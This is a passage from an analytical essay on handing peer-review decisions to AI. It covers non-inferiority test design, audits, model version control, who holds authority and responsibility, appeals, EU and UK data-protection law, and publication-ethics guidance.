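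The comparison fails if the human screeners secretly use AI, which is a serious risk given that AI apparently wrote a fifth of ICLR's reviews. If the screeners copied their verdicts from a chatbot, the test would be comparing one AI with another, and the AI under test would seem to perform as well as people. At least some of the screeners may have to work under supervision or on a platform without access to outside tools.

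AAAI's 2026 pilot showed that using AI to review a whole conference's submissions is practical. However, the pilot could not serve as a shadow evaluation, because the AI system gave no verdicts and the committee could read its reviews.

After a successful evaluation, a venue could first use AI to check human decisions, as the GRE does, before relying on it. A person would still screen each paper first, and if the AI's verdict differed sharply, a second person would screen it too. This could catch mistakes immediately, and the venue would keep collecting independent verdicts as long as the first screener never saw the AI's.

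### The margin and the number of papers

No experiment can prove that two error rates are exactly equal. A non-inferiority test asks whether AI could plausibly be worse than people by more than an agreed amount. If people make the wrong decision on a share *p* of papers and the margin is *d*, the number of papers needed in each group is approximately

n = 2p(1 − p)(z_α + z_β)²/d².

The two *z* values set the risks of a wrong conclusion. For a one-sided 5% test, z_α is 1.645, which means that an AI exactly *d* worse than people has a 5% chance of passing. For 80% power, z_β is 0.842, which means that an AI exactly as good as people has an 80% chance of passing. If people err on 10% of papers and the margin is 2 percentage points, then

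n = 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 × (1.645 + 0.842)²/0.02² ≈ 2,800,

or 5,600 papers for the two groups. To pass, the AI's measured error rate could be at most about 0.7 points above the human one, and the remaining 1.3 points allow for chance. An equally good AI would still fail one time in five. An AI with a true error rate of 9% would pass about 98% of the time, so a venue with a slightly better AI has little to fear from the test.

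The margin affects the number far more than the human error rate does:

| Human error rate | 1-point margin | 2-point margin | 3-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,900 per group | 1,500 per group | 700 per group |
| 10% | 11,100 per group | 2,800 per group | 1,200 per group |
| 20% | 19,800 per group | 4,900 per group | 2,200 per group |

A conference with 30,000 submissions could manage most of these. A journal that receives 500 papers a year would need 11 years to collect 5,600, and by then the AI would have been replaced several times. Journals could pool their papers, but the result would be an average across fields, and AI might review well in some and poorly in others.

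The shadow evaluation reduces the work the test requires, because people and AI judge the same papers. If their errors are independent, about 2,800 papers in total are enough. The reference panel needs to read only the papers on which they disagree. When they agree, both are right or both are wrong, so the paper does not affect the difference between their error rates. If each has an error rate of 10% and the errors are independent, they disagree on 18% of papers, which leaves the panel about 500 to read. The panel should also read a random sample of the papers on which they agree, since otherwise the venue would not know whether people's error rate was 10% or how often both missed the same flaw.

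Statistics can't determine how large the margin should be. A margin of 2 percentage points on a 10% error rate is a relative loss of a fifth, the same as MASAI allowed, but that doesn't make it right for papers. If AI screened 18,000 papers a year, that margin would allow up to 360 additional wrong decisions. The people who approve the rule should be able to explain what the venue gains in return, such as faster decisions or more time for reviewers to spend on difficult papers. If the venue gains very little, the margin should be close to zero, or the venue should leave the task to people.

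Margins can also add up. If each new AI is allowed to be up to 2 percentage points worse than the one it replaces, the error rate could rise from 10% to 20% over five replacements, even though every AI passed its test. Every new AI should therefore be compared with the original human baseline, or with people doing the task now if they have improved.

### Handing over the clear cases

The exam boards and MASAI all kept people on the cases that were difficult for AI, and a venue could do the same. It might let AI screen only papers where its verdict stays the same over several runs and where it can point to a specific passage as evidence. The venue would need to use the shadow evaluation to check whether these signs predict accuracy, because AI reviewers can agree and still be wrong.

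The venue should choose the cut-off using one batch of papers and test it on another. If it tries many cut-offs on the same batch and keeps the best, some of the apparent accuracy will be due to luck.

The human baseline also has to come from the clear cases alone. Suppose people err on 13% of all papers, roughly the rate implied by the NeurIPS experiment, but on 10% of the 18,000 papers that are clear to the AI and 17.5% of the other 12,000. An AI that errs on 12.5% of the clear papers would be 2.5 points worse than the people it replaced, which exceeds the margin. Compared with their overall rate, though, it would look slightly better.

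Papers close to the threshold deserve human attention even when the AI's confidence is high, because a small mistake can reverse the outcome. Texas is adopting a similar rule for school tests. Texas Education Agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level* explains that a state law requires people to rescore certain reading tests from the 2027–28 school year. The agency began earlier, in December 2025, with automatic rescoring of essays by students within one point of the next performance level.

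Selective handover reduces the saving, but perhaps not by much. In the example, people screen 12,000 papers instead of 30,000, which is 60% fewer. Those papers are the hardest ones, so the work will probably fall by less than 60%.

### Finding the papers that AI wrongly rejects

Once AI is in charge of a task, the venue stops learning how people would have done it. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* makes this point about autonomous eye screening, which gains speed and reach but loses the continual feedback that clinicians used to provide. In peer review, reviewers may still find the flaw in a bad paper that AI lets through, but nobody checks a sound paper that AI rejects, and the venue records only a successful rejection. An AI that became steadily harsher could appear to improve, because reviewers would see fewer bad papers.

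The remedy is to send some papers to human reviewers regardless of the AI's verdict. Suppose the AI rejects 6,000 of the 18,000 papers it screens. The venue sends a random tenth of the 6,000 on to full review. The reviewers don't know which papers these are, and their decision stands. If the panel then finds that 30 of the 600 were sound, the venue can estimate that 5% of all the AI's rejections, or 300 papers, were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.3% to 6.7%, or 200 to 400 papers. Without this sample, the venue would know only about the wrongly rejected papers whose authors complained.

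Complaints are a poor substitute for measuring how often scores are wrong. Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* reports that about a third of the scores went up when Texas re-marked thousands of tests at the Dallas school district's request. That doesn't mean a third of all scores were too low, since a district normally chooses the tests where it expects to gain.

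For the overall error rate, the venue also needs a random audit of everything the AI has screened. If the reference panel reads 1,000 papers and finds errors in 10%, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9/1,000) ≈ 1.9 percentage points.

The true rate is then probably between 8.1% and 11.9%. With three specialists on each paper, the audit takes 3,000 long readings, compared with at least 90,000 ordinary reviews if every submission gets three. That is a lot of extra work, but a conference of this size could manage it.

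An average can still hide serious harm to a small field. If a field supplies 5% of the papers, an audit of 1,000 will include about 50 of them. An error rate of 30% in that field would add only one percentage point to the overall rate, and the estimate for the field would be uncertain by about 13 points either way. In their guidelines, Williamson and colleagues ask for evidence on how automated scoring affects subgroups, and the Texas agency checked its engine's performance for different groups of students. A conference would have to audit extra papers from small fields and from fields that use unusual methods, where AI seems most likely to go wrong.

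The audit should cover human work too. The Texas Tribune reported in September 2026 that an annual review in Texas had changed some students' scores and raised the ratings of nine schools and five districts. The automated engine had not graded any of the affected responses, so checking only the AI would have missed these errors. A venue that checks only the AI also can't tell whether people still do better than it does.

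### Returning the task to people

The rule should state in advance what result would end the experiment. A venue that waits for bad results before deciding what counts as bad will be under pressure to explain them away, because by then it will have saved money and its staff will have moved on to other work. In the example, the venue might stop using AI for the task if the annual audit of 1,000 papers found more than 120 errors, the number allowed by the human error rate plus the margin.

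| True error rate of the AI | Chance that the audit returns the task to people |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2% |
| 11% | 14% |
| 12% | 48% |
| 13% | 81% |
| 14% | 96% |

The audit would rarely remove a good AI and would almost always detect one that had become much worse. An AI exactly at the limit would pass about half the time. A venue that found this too lenient could lower the limit to 110 errors, but it would then remove an AI as good as people roughly one year in seven. A larger audit would improve both figures. The venue would set a separate limit for mistaken rejections in the same way.

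Researchers at ETS deliberately biased a scoring model to simulate training it on less able candidates (Breyer, Attali and colleagues, 2014, *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine*). A conference could test its audit in a similar way, by running a deliberately weakened AI reviewer without using its reviews in decisions and checking whether the audit detects the problem.

Pearson has already returned part of one automated task to people. Its PTE Academic, an English test for people who want to study abroad, used to send speaking responses to human raters only when the scoring engine flagged them as anomalous. Candidates learned to recite memorised templates. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025) describes how low-skill test takers use such templates to fool automated scoring, and finds that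 the models that detect templates need regular updating. According to TOEFL Resources' *The PTE Now Has Human Raters*, people now judge the content of every response to two of the speaking tasks, while AI still scores pronunciation and other features. Pearson's *Maintaining test integrity through integration of human judgement and AI systems* says the company wants expert human judgement to be central to its systems.

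The problem came from candidates who adapted to the machine. Authors could do the same, so a venue has to keep auditing the AI after authors know what it rewards. Pearson's partial reversal is also a sensible model. If authors learned to disguise weak experiments but not false proofs, a conference could return only the experimental papers to human reviewers.

TOEFL Resources' *More on Templates and Human Raters* explains that Pearson's raters see an AI estimate of how far each response relies on templates. This part of Pearson's solution is less attractive because the estimate could anchor their judgement, though it may also help them spot a template they don't know. Texas hides the engine's score from its markers, and reviewers in an audit should likewise work without seeing the AI's assessment.

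A venue can return to human review only if it still has people to do the work. The Austin Chronicle's *Making the Grade* reports that Texas hired roughly 15,000 human scorers in 2023 and almost 10,000 fewer in 2024, saving about $9.8 million. If the scoring engine failed one spring, the state could not easily find and train 10,000 people before the results were due. A conference would have the same difficulty, and it would be worse if younger researchers had never screened a paper. Reviewing the 12,000 difficult papers and doing the audits would keep some people in practice. The venue should also have a plan for a year in which the AI is suddenly unavailable, such as delaying decisions or limiting submissions per author.

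### Testing each new version

A test result applies only to the system tested, so the success of the first autonomous eye-screening system did not exempt a later version or a rival system from new studies. The makers of the first system adapted it to a cheaper handheld camera that takes one image of each eye instead of two. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias* describes their 2023 study of the new version at eight primary care sites, with endpoints and statistical tests they had discussed with the FDA and registered publicly. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of the rival system with more than 1,200 patients, reported in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*.

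Peer review would need new tests far more often. A new model may be better on average and still make mistakes that the old one did not, such as rejecting papers written in an unfamiliar style. Changing the prompt can also matter. Baumann and colleagues warn that undocumented details of the set-up can change how well an AI reviewer appears to perform. If a company updates its model without telling the venue, the test result no longer applies. A venue should run an open-weight model itself or have a contract that guarantees a fixed version.

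Slow trials are a poor fit for such a fast-moving technology. MASAI enrolled its first participants in April 2021 and published its final results in January 2026. A conference can test new versions of an AI reviewer much faster if it keeps the papers from its shadow evaluation, along with the human and reference decisions. At AAAI's cost of under a dollar per paper, running each version on all 2,800 papers would cost less than $2,800. The panel would need to read only the papers where the verdict had changed and nobody had yet established the right answer.

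If the new version's verdict differs from the old one's on 1% of the stored papers, its error rate on them can't have risen by more than 1 percentage point, even if every change was for the worse. The venue could approve such an update quickly. If 15% of the verdicts changed, the update would need a full evaluation, even if the developer promised that the new model was better.

But the stored papers will go out of date. Some will be published and end up in training data, which would make new models look better than they are. Authors will also change how they write. Texas handles changes in writing by rebuilding its engine during each testing season, using the random sample of current answers that people have marked, and then evaluating it again. A conference should likewise test any substantially new version on part of the current year's submissions before letting it make decisions.

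### If there is no agreed truth

The most serious objection is that peer review has no correct answers, so an "error rate" measures only disagreement with whoever sits on the panel. Essay marking went ahead without solving the same problem. Center for Assessment's *Balancing Skepticism and Utility in Machine Scoring* concedes that testing programmes partly rely on faith that their procedures control bias in human scores. ACARA's *An Evaluation of Automated Scoring of NAPLAN Persuasive Writing* notes that human scoring limits how well a machine can be shown to perform.

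Part of the difficulty is ordinary noise, which statistics can handle. Casabianca and colleagues separate a machine's error from the raters' own by defining an answer's true score *T* as the average score that many human raters would give it. If *M* is the machine's score, *H* is one person's score and σ² is the variance of individual human scores around *T*, then

MSE(M, T) = MSE(M, H) − σ²,

where MSE is the mean squared error. Suppose that an AI's scores for papers have a mean squared error of 2.0 when compared with single reviewers. If two reviewers' scores for the same paper have a mean squared difference of 3.0, σ² is half of that, or 1.5. The AI's error relative to the average reviewer is then only 0.5, while that of a single human reviewer is 1.5. So an AI can disagree with every individual reviewer and still be closer to their shared opinion than any of them. But the calculation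 treats that shared opinion as the truth. If most reviewers are prejudiced against a method, the AI that shares the prejudice gets the best score.

Noise in the reference panel is more dangerous, because it helps a bad AI pass. Suppose human reviewers have a true error rate of 10%, the AI has one of 12%, and the panel is wrong on a random 10% of papers. Human reviewers will then appear to be wrong on 18% of papers and the AI on 19.6%. The gap shrinks from 2 points to 1.6, so the AI looks closer to human reviewers than it is. To keep the test as strict as before, the venue would have to reduce the margin to 1.6 points and increase each group from about 2,800 papers to 7,100. Spending more on a careful panel may therefore be cheaper than collecting more papers.

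How much of the objection remains depends on the task. Specialists can usually agree on whether a step in a proof is false once someone has pointed to it. Whether an experiment has adequate controls is less clear, but a panel that must give its reasons and can question the authors will probably settle most cases. The venue can leave out papers on which the panel stays divided, as long as it reports how many there were and doesn't hand similar papers over to the AI.

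The objection is much stronger for significance, because a panel of three can't predict a paper's influence any better than the reviewers could, and more time may not help. The objection also applies to claims that people judge significance well, so it doesn't show that people should keep the task. A venue could still test whether AI disagrees with people more than they disagree with one another, but it could not call the difference an error rate. It would then have to decide whose judgement of significance should count, because a non-inferiority test can't settle that.

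## Authority, responsibility and appeal

However well an AI screens papers, it can reject them only if someone gives it that power. Someone also has to answer to the author when the AI misjudges a paper. Lin and colleagues raised both issues but said little about appeals.

### Who may hand over the decision

An editor makes decisions on behalf of the journal's owner, usually a publisher or a learned society (a membership body for researchers in one field). Editors often delegate tasks, and nobody objects when software checks the format of references. Letting an AI reject papers is a bigger step because it changes what the journal offers its authors and readers. An editor who did this without the owner's approval would be giving away the owner's authority.

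A learned society has a better claim than a commercial publisher to decide whether AI should review papers for its journals. Its members include many of the people whose papers the AI would judge, and they can vote out the leadership if they dislike the result. A commercial publisher may have the legal power to automate its journals, but it also keeps the money it saves, so it should at least need the editorial board's agreement. Funders can decide for their own grants, within the law that set them up, but paying for research gives them no authority over the journals that publish it.

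The gentlest way to introduce AI review would be to ask authors to volunteer their own papers. But if the AI scored papers more generously than human reviewers do, volunteers would take places from other authors at conferences with limited room. Consent would also mean little if every leading venue in a field required AI review.

The AI's supplier has the weakest claim to authority but may have a lot of practical control, since an unannounced update could change which papers are accepted. Companies that sell leading models also employ researchers who submit papers to AI conferences, so a supplier could end up running the AI that reviews its competitors' papers.

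The body that governs the venue should probably decide whether to give AI a reviewing task, after consulting authors and reviewers. It should hand over one task at a time and for a fixed period, after which the task returns to people unless the body votes to renew the arrangement. The independent evaluator that Lin and colleagues suggested could report how well the AI performs, but that wouldn't entitle the evaluator to make the decision.

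### Whether accuracy is enough

Suppose a venue handles 10,000 papers, and people get 10% of the decisions wrong while an AI would get 8% wrong. If the venue keeps the people, it makes 200 extra mistakes, and some of the authors it wrongly rejects may lose a job or a grant as a result. A general preference for human judgement seems a poor reason to give those authors. Porsdam Mann and colleagues judge AI by the same comparison, but they want it to assist reviewers, not replace them.

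One objection is that accuracy does not confer authority. A retired professor may judge papers better than any area chair at NeurIPS, but that doesn't entitle the professor to reject them. Defenders of AI can answer that the venue would appoint the AI, as it appoints area chairs, and that accuracy is a good reason to appoint it. This answer seems right, provided that the people appointing it have the authority to do so.

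A harder objection is that nobody can measure accuracy for much of what reviewers judge. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) drew ten common criteria from thirteen sets of reviewing guidelines. They concluded that reviewers deciding on a paper have relatively reliable evidence for only one criterion, complete reporting, and limited evidence for five others, including soundness and reproducibility. They think no reliable standard is available for novelty, significance, clarity and fit with the venue. The accuracy argument is therefore strong for narrow, checkable tasks but weak for a verdict on a whole paper.

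Others would reply that authors are owed judgement by their peers, however accurate the alternative. One argument is that a journal that calls itself peer-reviewed has promised authors that other researchers will judge their work, though the journal could escape this obligation by changing the label. Reciprocity gives the reply a firmer basis. A researcher who rejects a paper for its small sample has to meet the same standard in their own submissions, whereas an AI never has to meet the standards it applies. Porsdam Mann and colleagues add that peer review gives early-career researchers recognition and informal mentoring, which a more accurate verdict would not replace.

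Peer review often provides none of this. Editors desk-reject papers from outside their specialty, and AI apparently wrote a fifth of ICLR's reviews. These failures don't remove the entitlement, just as slow courts don't remove the right to a trial. But authors may care more about getting the right decision than about who makes it, because having a human reviewer does very little for them if that reviewer is tired and rejects a sound paper.

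The two sides could perhaps agree that authors should have a right to appeal to a human peer, even if there is no guarantee that one reads every paper first. Much would then depend on whether appeals worked.

### What researchers accept

Many researchers seem uneasy even about milder uses of AI. In a 2025 *Nature* survey of 5,229 academics, which Porsdam Mann and colleagues discuss, 52% said it was never appropriate for a reviewer to base a report on an AI's output without disclosing it, and 5% called it appropriate.

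Digital Scholarship's *Reviewers Increasingly Divided on the Use of Generative AI in Peer Review* (2025) describes a survey of reviewers in the physical sciences that IOP Publishing, a physics publisher, released in September 2025. Of the respondents, 41% expected generative AI to have a positive impact on peer review and 37% a negative one, while the share who were neutral or unsure had fallen from 36% to 22% in a year. When asked about papers they had co-authored, 57% said they would be unhappy if a reviewer used AI to write the report, and 42% if the reviewer used it only to augment the report.

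Use of AI in peer review has grown anyway. In a survey of roughly 1,600 researchers by the publisher Frontiers, more than half had used it, including 77% of those in China and 31% in North America, according to NISO's *New Report Highlights Growth in Use of AI by Peer Reviewers* (2026). Members of an international society might therefore disagree by region. Researchers who use AI when reviewing may also not want it to judge their own work.

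Lemberger and colleagues came closest to asking about replacement. The researchers they surveyed had compared AI reviews with human ones, and overwhelmingly preferred using AI to check their own papers before submission over having it replace reviewers.

The *Nature* and IOP questions concern individual reviewers who use AI, sometimes secretly. Researchers might feel differently about a system that the venue had tested and labelled, with a right of appeal. A society that claims to act for its members should ask them about such a system before handing any part of peer review over to it.

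### Two alternatives to replacement

Two proposals from 2026 reject the choice between AI as an assistant and AI as a replacement. The first, which Wang, Spinde and colleagues call mutual supervision (*Position*, 2026), has two halves, and the people and systems in one half don't see what the other half produces.

In the first half, an AI writes a structured review without a score. Several human supervisors, who need not be experts, read that review and can skim the paper. Each then scores the paper and explains the score. In the second half, human reviewers write reviews without scores. The AI infers a score from each review and flags reviews that seem superficial, mistaken or too harsh. The area chair receives all of this and decides.

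If the two halves disagree, the area chair looks more closely and can give less weight to a review that the AI has flagged. The proposal contains no formula for resolving these disagreements, and Wang, Spinde and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet know how chairs should respond to them. Authors need to answer an AI criticism only if a human supervisor considers it relevant, which would spare them the long lists of minor points that AI reviews tend to contain.

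They tried the procedure on one borderline paper that ICLR had rejected in 2025. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8, an average of 5.75. The AI inferred scores averaging 7 from the text of the same four reviews. Four new supervisors, working from an AI review, gave the paper an average of 5.25, and the area chair still rejected it.

The gap between 5.75 and 7 shows how much power the AI would gain. A reviewer could still describe a flaw but would no longer decide how much it counts. Wang, Spinde and colleagues argue that the AI inflates all papers' scores alike and that better prompts could adjust for this. But AI reviewers inflate the scores of weak papers more, and subtracting the same amount from every score wouldn't correct that. Two of the four supervisors didn't look at the paper itself, so they knew about it only from the AI.

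The total reviewer time depends on how many papers go through both supervised AI review and full human review. Suppose that four people each spend four hours on a paper's human review, and four people each spend one hour supervising its AI review. Human review alone takes 1,600 hours for 100 papers. Putting all 100 through both stages takes 2,000 hours. If only 50 go on to human review after the AI stage, the total falls to 1,200 hours.

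Wang, Spinde and colleagues suggest that the full human reviews could focus on stronger or borderline papers. The saving would then come from papers that looked weak after the first half, and perhaps no expert would have read those in full. They could easily include a good paper that the AI had badly misread.

The second proposal, authority-constrained review, generalises this arrangement. A reviewer who writes a criticism should not also determine how much it counts. Before the final discussion, someone else checks whether each criticism that could decide the outcome is supported by the evidence, interprets the paper correctly, and identifies a flaw serious enough to justify its weight. Authors can challenge these criticisms. If a poorly supported judgement has influenced a decision, the venue records both the judgement and its correction.

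When the reviewer and the checker disagree, the chair compares their positions and can consult the manuscript and the other reviews. If that doesn't settle it, the chair can ask for clarification, give the criticism less weight or stop it from deciding the outcome by itself. The chair still has to accept or reject the paper. Discounting an unresolved objection makes acceptance more likely and discounting unresolved praise makes it less likely, so a venue would need to decide whether it would rather wrongly accept a paper or wrongly reject one.

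Checking adds work if people do all of it, though checking one criticism should take less time than writing a review. The effect on chairs is unclear. In the trial that both papers describe, the area chair found the decision neither clearly harder nor clearly easier, and one chair's experience with one paper is very little evidence.

The first step that *Position* recommends is the most practical part of the two proposals. Human reviewers would write their reviews as usual but without scores, and the AI would point out possible problems to the chairs. Experts would still read every paper, and a conference could compare the resulting decisions with ordinary ones.

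### Who answers for a mistake

If an AI rejects a sound paper because it misread a table, the author needs someone who can reopen the decision and explain what went wrong. An author is unlikely to complain if the AI accepts a flawed clinical trial, but doctors and patients need someone to correct or retract the paper.

Editors should answer for decisions that they had the time, information and power to change. An editor often has all three for a single paper, but an editor who has to confirm a hundred AI rejections in an afternoon doesn't have the time. Blaming that editor would mainly protect whoever designed the job.

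The venue chose the AI, the task and the acceptable error rate. It also gets the savings and can reopen any decision. It should therefore answer to authors and readers, even for errors it knew would occur at some rate. Porsdam Mann and colleagues likewise want journals and publishers to take explicit responsibility for any system they run or license. Human reviewers would remain responsible for reports they write with AI's help.

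The developer knows more about the model than the venue does, but it normally doesn't see the disputed paper or set the threshold for rejection. The developer should answer to the venue if it breaks its promises, for example by changing the model without notice or training it on confidential manuscripts. An author who has no contract with the developer could then complain to the venue, which could try to recover any loss from the developer.

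This works only if the venue can negotiate. A small learned society may have to accept a large AI company's standard terms. Wang, Spinde and colleagues point out that commercial models perform well without much adaptation but raise concerns about privacy, cost and control, while open models are more transparent but may take more effort to set up. Porsdam Mann and colleagues note that some suppliers' contracts already rule out training on customers' data. Such terms protect manuscripts but don't stop a supplier from raising its price or withdrawing the model halfway through a review cycle. A venue that depends on one supplier should have a second system it has already tested.

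An independent assessor should be responsible for the test. If it used a biased sample or hid a poor result, it shares the blame for what follows. It can't reasonably be responsible for each wrong decision, because a system with an honestly reported error rate of 10% will still make mistakes. The assessor's independence depends on who pays it, and a developer that chooses its own assessor will probably prefer a lenient one.

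Whether anyone would have to pay compensation is much less certain. An author would probably have to show that a proper review would have led to acceptance. That would be difficult, given how often the two NeurIPS committees disagreed.

Lin and colleagues first gave a more radical answer, writing that in the independent phase "ASPR itself is the main body of responsibility". This fits their definition of ASPR, in which computers stop being tools and have something like a human's standing in the process. They then asked who else might share liability.

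It is hard to see how the AI could bear this responsibility. It can write an explanation or an apology, but it has no money for compensation and can reopen a case only if somebody has given it the power to do so. Courts hold companies liable even though they aren't people, but companies have assets and directors. A venue could attach an insurance fund to its AI, but someone would have to decide who pays into it. Calling the AI responsible might even do harm, because the people able to fix it would have less reason to do so. The AI would be responsible only in the sense that its output caused the decision.

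### What an appeal would need

An author can't contest a rejection if the only explanation is a score of 3.1. The venue has to give the specific reason for the rejection and identify the passage it is based on. If the reason is a missing control group, for example, the author can then reply that the control group is in the appendix.

The reason an AI gives may not be what produced its verdict, so the venue should also keep the manuscript file, the model version, the prompt and the output of every run, along with a note of what any human saw and did. Whoever hears the appeal could then correct a misread table, for example, and rerun the system to see whether the verdict changes. That person needs all of these records, but authors don't, and full access to the prompts might help them game the system.

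LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on automated decisions in the UK public sector, calls for human review that is "timely, meaningful, and competent". In peer review, that would probably mean review by a specialist who took no part in the original decision and has the power to reverse it. To limit anchoring, the specialist could read the disputed passage and the author's reply before seeing the AI's overall verdict. An appeal that succeeds after a conference has fixed its programme is of little use to the author, so AI rejections should come early enough for a paper reinstated on appeal to get a full review.

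Appeals can probably scale if they are narrow. At the conference whose AI rejects 6,000 papers a year, appeals would take 1,200 hours if authors contested a tenth of the rejections and a specialist spent two hours on each. If authors contested every rejection, appeals would take 12,000 hours. Giving all 6,000 papers three reviews of four hours each would take 72,000 hours, so the AI would still save most of the work.

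A venue may find it harder to recruit enough specialists at short notice than to find the hours for appeals, especially if authors have an AI draft them. The venue could allow one short appeal per paper and require it to identify a factual error. A fee would also discourage weak appeals, but Wang, Spinde and colleagues' objection to submission fees also applies to appeal fees, because wealthy groups would pay readily and poorer ones might not.

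An appeal about significance takes much more work to resolve. Because it involves no specific error to check, such as a misread table, the specialist may have to review the whole paper. This is a good reason to let AI reject papers only for flaws that people can check.

Lin and colleagues' early design offers resubmission as the only remedy. That is a poor substitute for an appeal, because an AI that misread a table the first time may well misread it again. Readers would need a separate way to challenge a wrong acceptance, and the venue would still need its random audits.

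### Binding law

The most relevant binding rules come from data protection law, but no court appears to have applied them to a rejected paper. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

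Peer review probably involves personal data. In a 2017 case about an Irish accountancy exam, the EU's highest court held that a candidate's answers and the examiner's comments were both the candidate's personal data. Manuscripts and reviews look similar to those answers and comments, though a venue could still argue that its AI evaluates a proof rather than the person who wrote it.

It is also uncertain whether a rejection affects an author significantly enough for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of online credit and automated recruitment as examples. Baumann and colleagues say that acceptance at a top AI conference can change someone's career, which supports the argument that it applies. The argument would be stronger if an applicant lost a grant that pays their salary, and weaker for a desk rejection that leaves the author free to submit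 elsewhere the next day.

The exceptions may not help a venue much. It would struggle to show that automation is necessary when people have always done the job. Consent must be freely given, so authors would probably need a real option of human review. Every co-author might also have to consent.

A decision can fall under Article 22 even if a human signs it. The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided by the Court of Justice of the EU and usually known as SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency for her data, and it told her roughly how it calculated scores but called the details a trade secret. It also said that its clients made the actual decisions.

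The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the client "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract, as quoted by the law firm Michalsons. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court as observing that a low score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases".

By analogy, if area chairs nearly always rejected papers to which a supplier's AI gave low scores, the score could count as the decision. This comes close to the counterfactual test, but the court relied on how often refusals followed low scores and didn't ask whether the bank would have refused the same people without them. The ruling also concerned a credit agency that sold scores to other companies, so its application to a conference that runs its own AI is less certain. According to DataGuidance, Hamburg's data protection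 regulator said on the day of the judgment that a computer's suggestions could count as decisions if they play a significant role. Courts don't have to follow the regulator's opinion.

The case also shows why venues need good contracts with suppliers. Under the GDPR, people can ask for meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. The German court that referred the case worried that the bank would have a duty to give this information but wouldn't have it, while SCHUFA might have no duty to give it. A venue that buys scores from an AI company could be in the same position as the bank.

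Article 22 may change, because the European Commission has proposed amending it in a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the amendment would weaken what is now a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that an early compromise among member states had dropped the change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the governments' agreed position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported the next day that negotiations with the other EU institutions were still to come, so the existing Article 22 remained the law.

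The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the country's version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the new approach as more permissive and built around safeguards. Organisations must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or religion.

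If these rules cover peer review, a British journal could generally let an AI reject papers as long as it offered a proper appeal. A journal under EU law would first have to fit one of the exceptions. An editor who approves AI rejections with one click is probably not meaningfully involved, but this is also untested. Ministers can define meaningful involvement through regulations, and the UK's data protection regulator began consulting on new guidance in March 2026.

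The EU AI Act is less likely to apply. It imposes its main duties on "high-risk" systems, and the uses listed in Annex III include student admissions and marking, recruitment and the management of workers, credit scoring, and access to essential public benefits. The list doesn't mention scholarly publishing or research grants, and none of the main amendments that Addleshaw Goddard (2026) listed in March would add them.

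Some uses of AI are borderline under the Act. A university that used AI to rank job applicants by their papers would be using it for recruitment, and one that used AI to mark theses would be using it to assess students. A funder choosing fellows whose salaries it pays is doing something like hiring. Awarding an ordinary project grant is less like hiring. How the Act would treat fellowships or project grants is untested.

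### Professional guidance

Two bodies influence what many journals do, although neither makes law. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) is a membership organisation for journals and publishers, and the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) issues recommendations that many medical journals follow. A journal can include either body's guidance in its own policies and then enforce it against authors and reviewers.

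COPE's best-known position on AI is that a tool can't be an author, because it can't take responsibility for the work. IOP Publishing cites this position in Research Information's *Navigating the future of peer review in the age of generative AI* to explain why it bars reviewers from using generative AI to write any part of a report. COPE's position is about authorship, and IOP itself extended it to reviewers. But the reason behind the position counts against Lin and colleagues' claim, because it is difficult to see how an AI that can't take responsibility for a paper could take responsibility for rejecting one.

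COPE also expects its members to have a clear procedure for complaints and appeals. COPE itself doesn't overturn editorial decisions, so an author can't appeal to it against a decision made by a journal's AI.

Under the ICMJE's recommendations, as revised in 2024, reviewers should ask the journal's permission before using AI and should not upload manuscripts where confidentiality isn't assured. *The promise and perils of AI use in peer review* (Hoch, 2025) explains why a publisher such as PLOS might restrict reviewers this way while exploring its own tools. Those tools keep manuscripts inside a system the publisher controls, which addresses confidentiality but doesn't prevent papers from being wrongly rejected.
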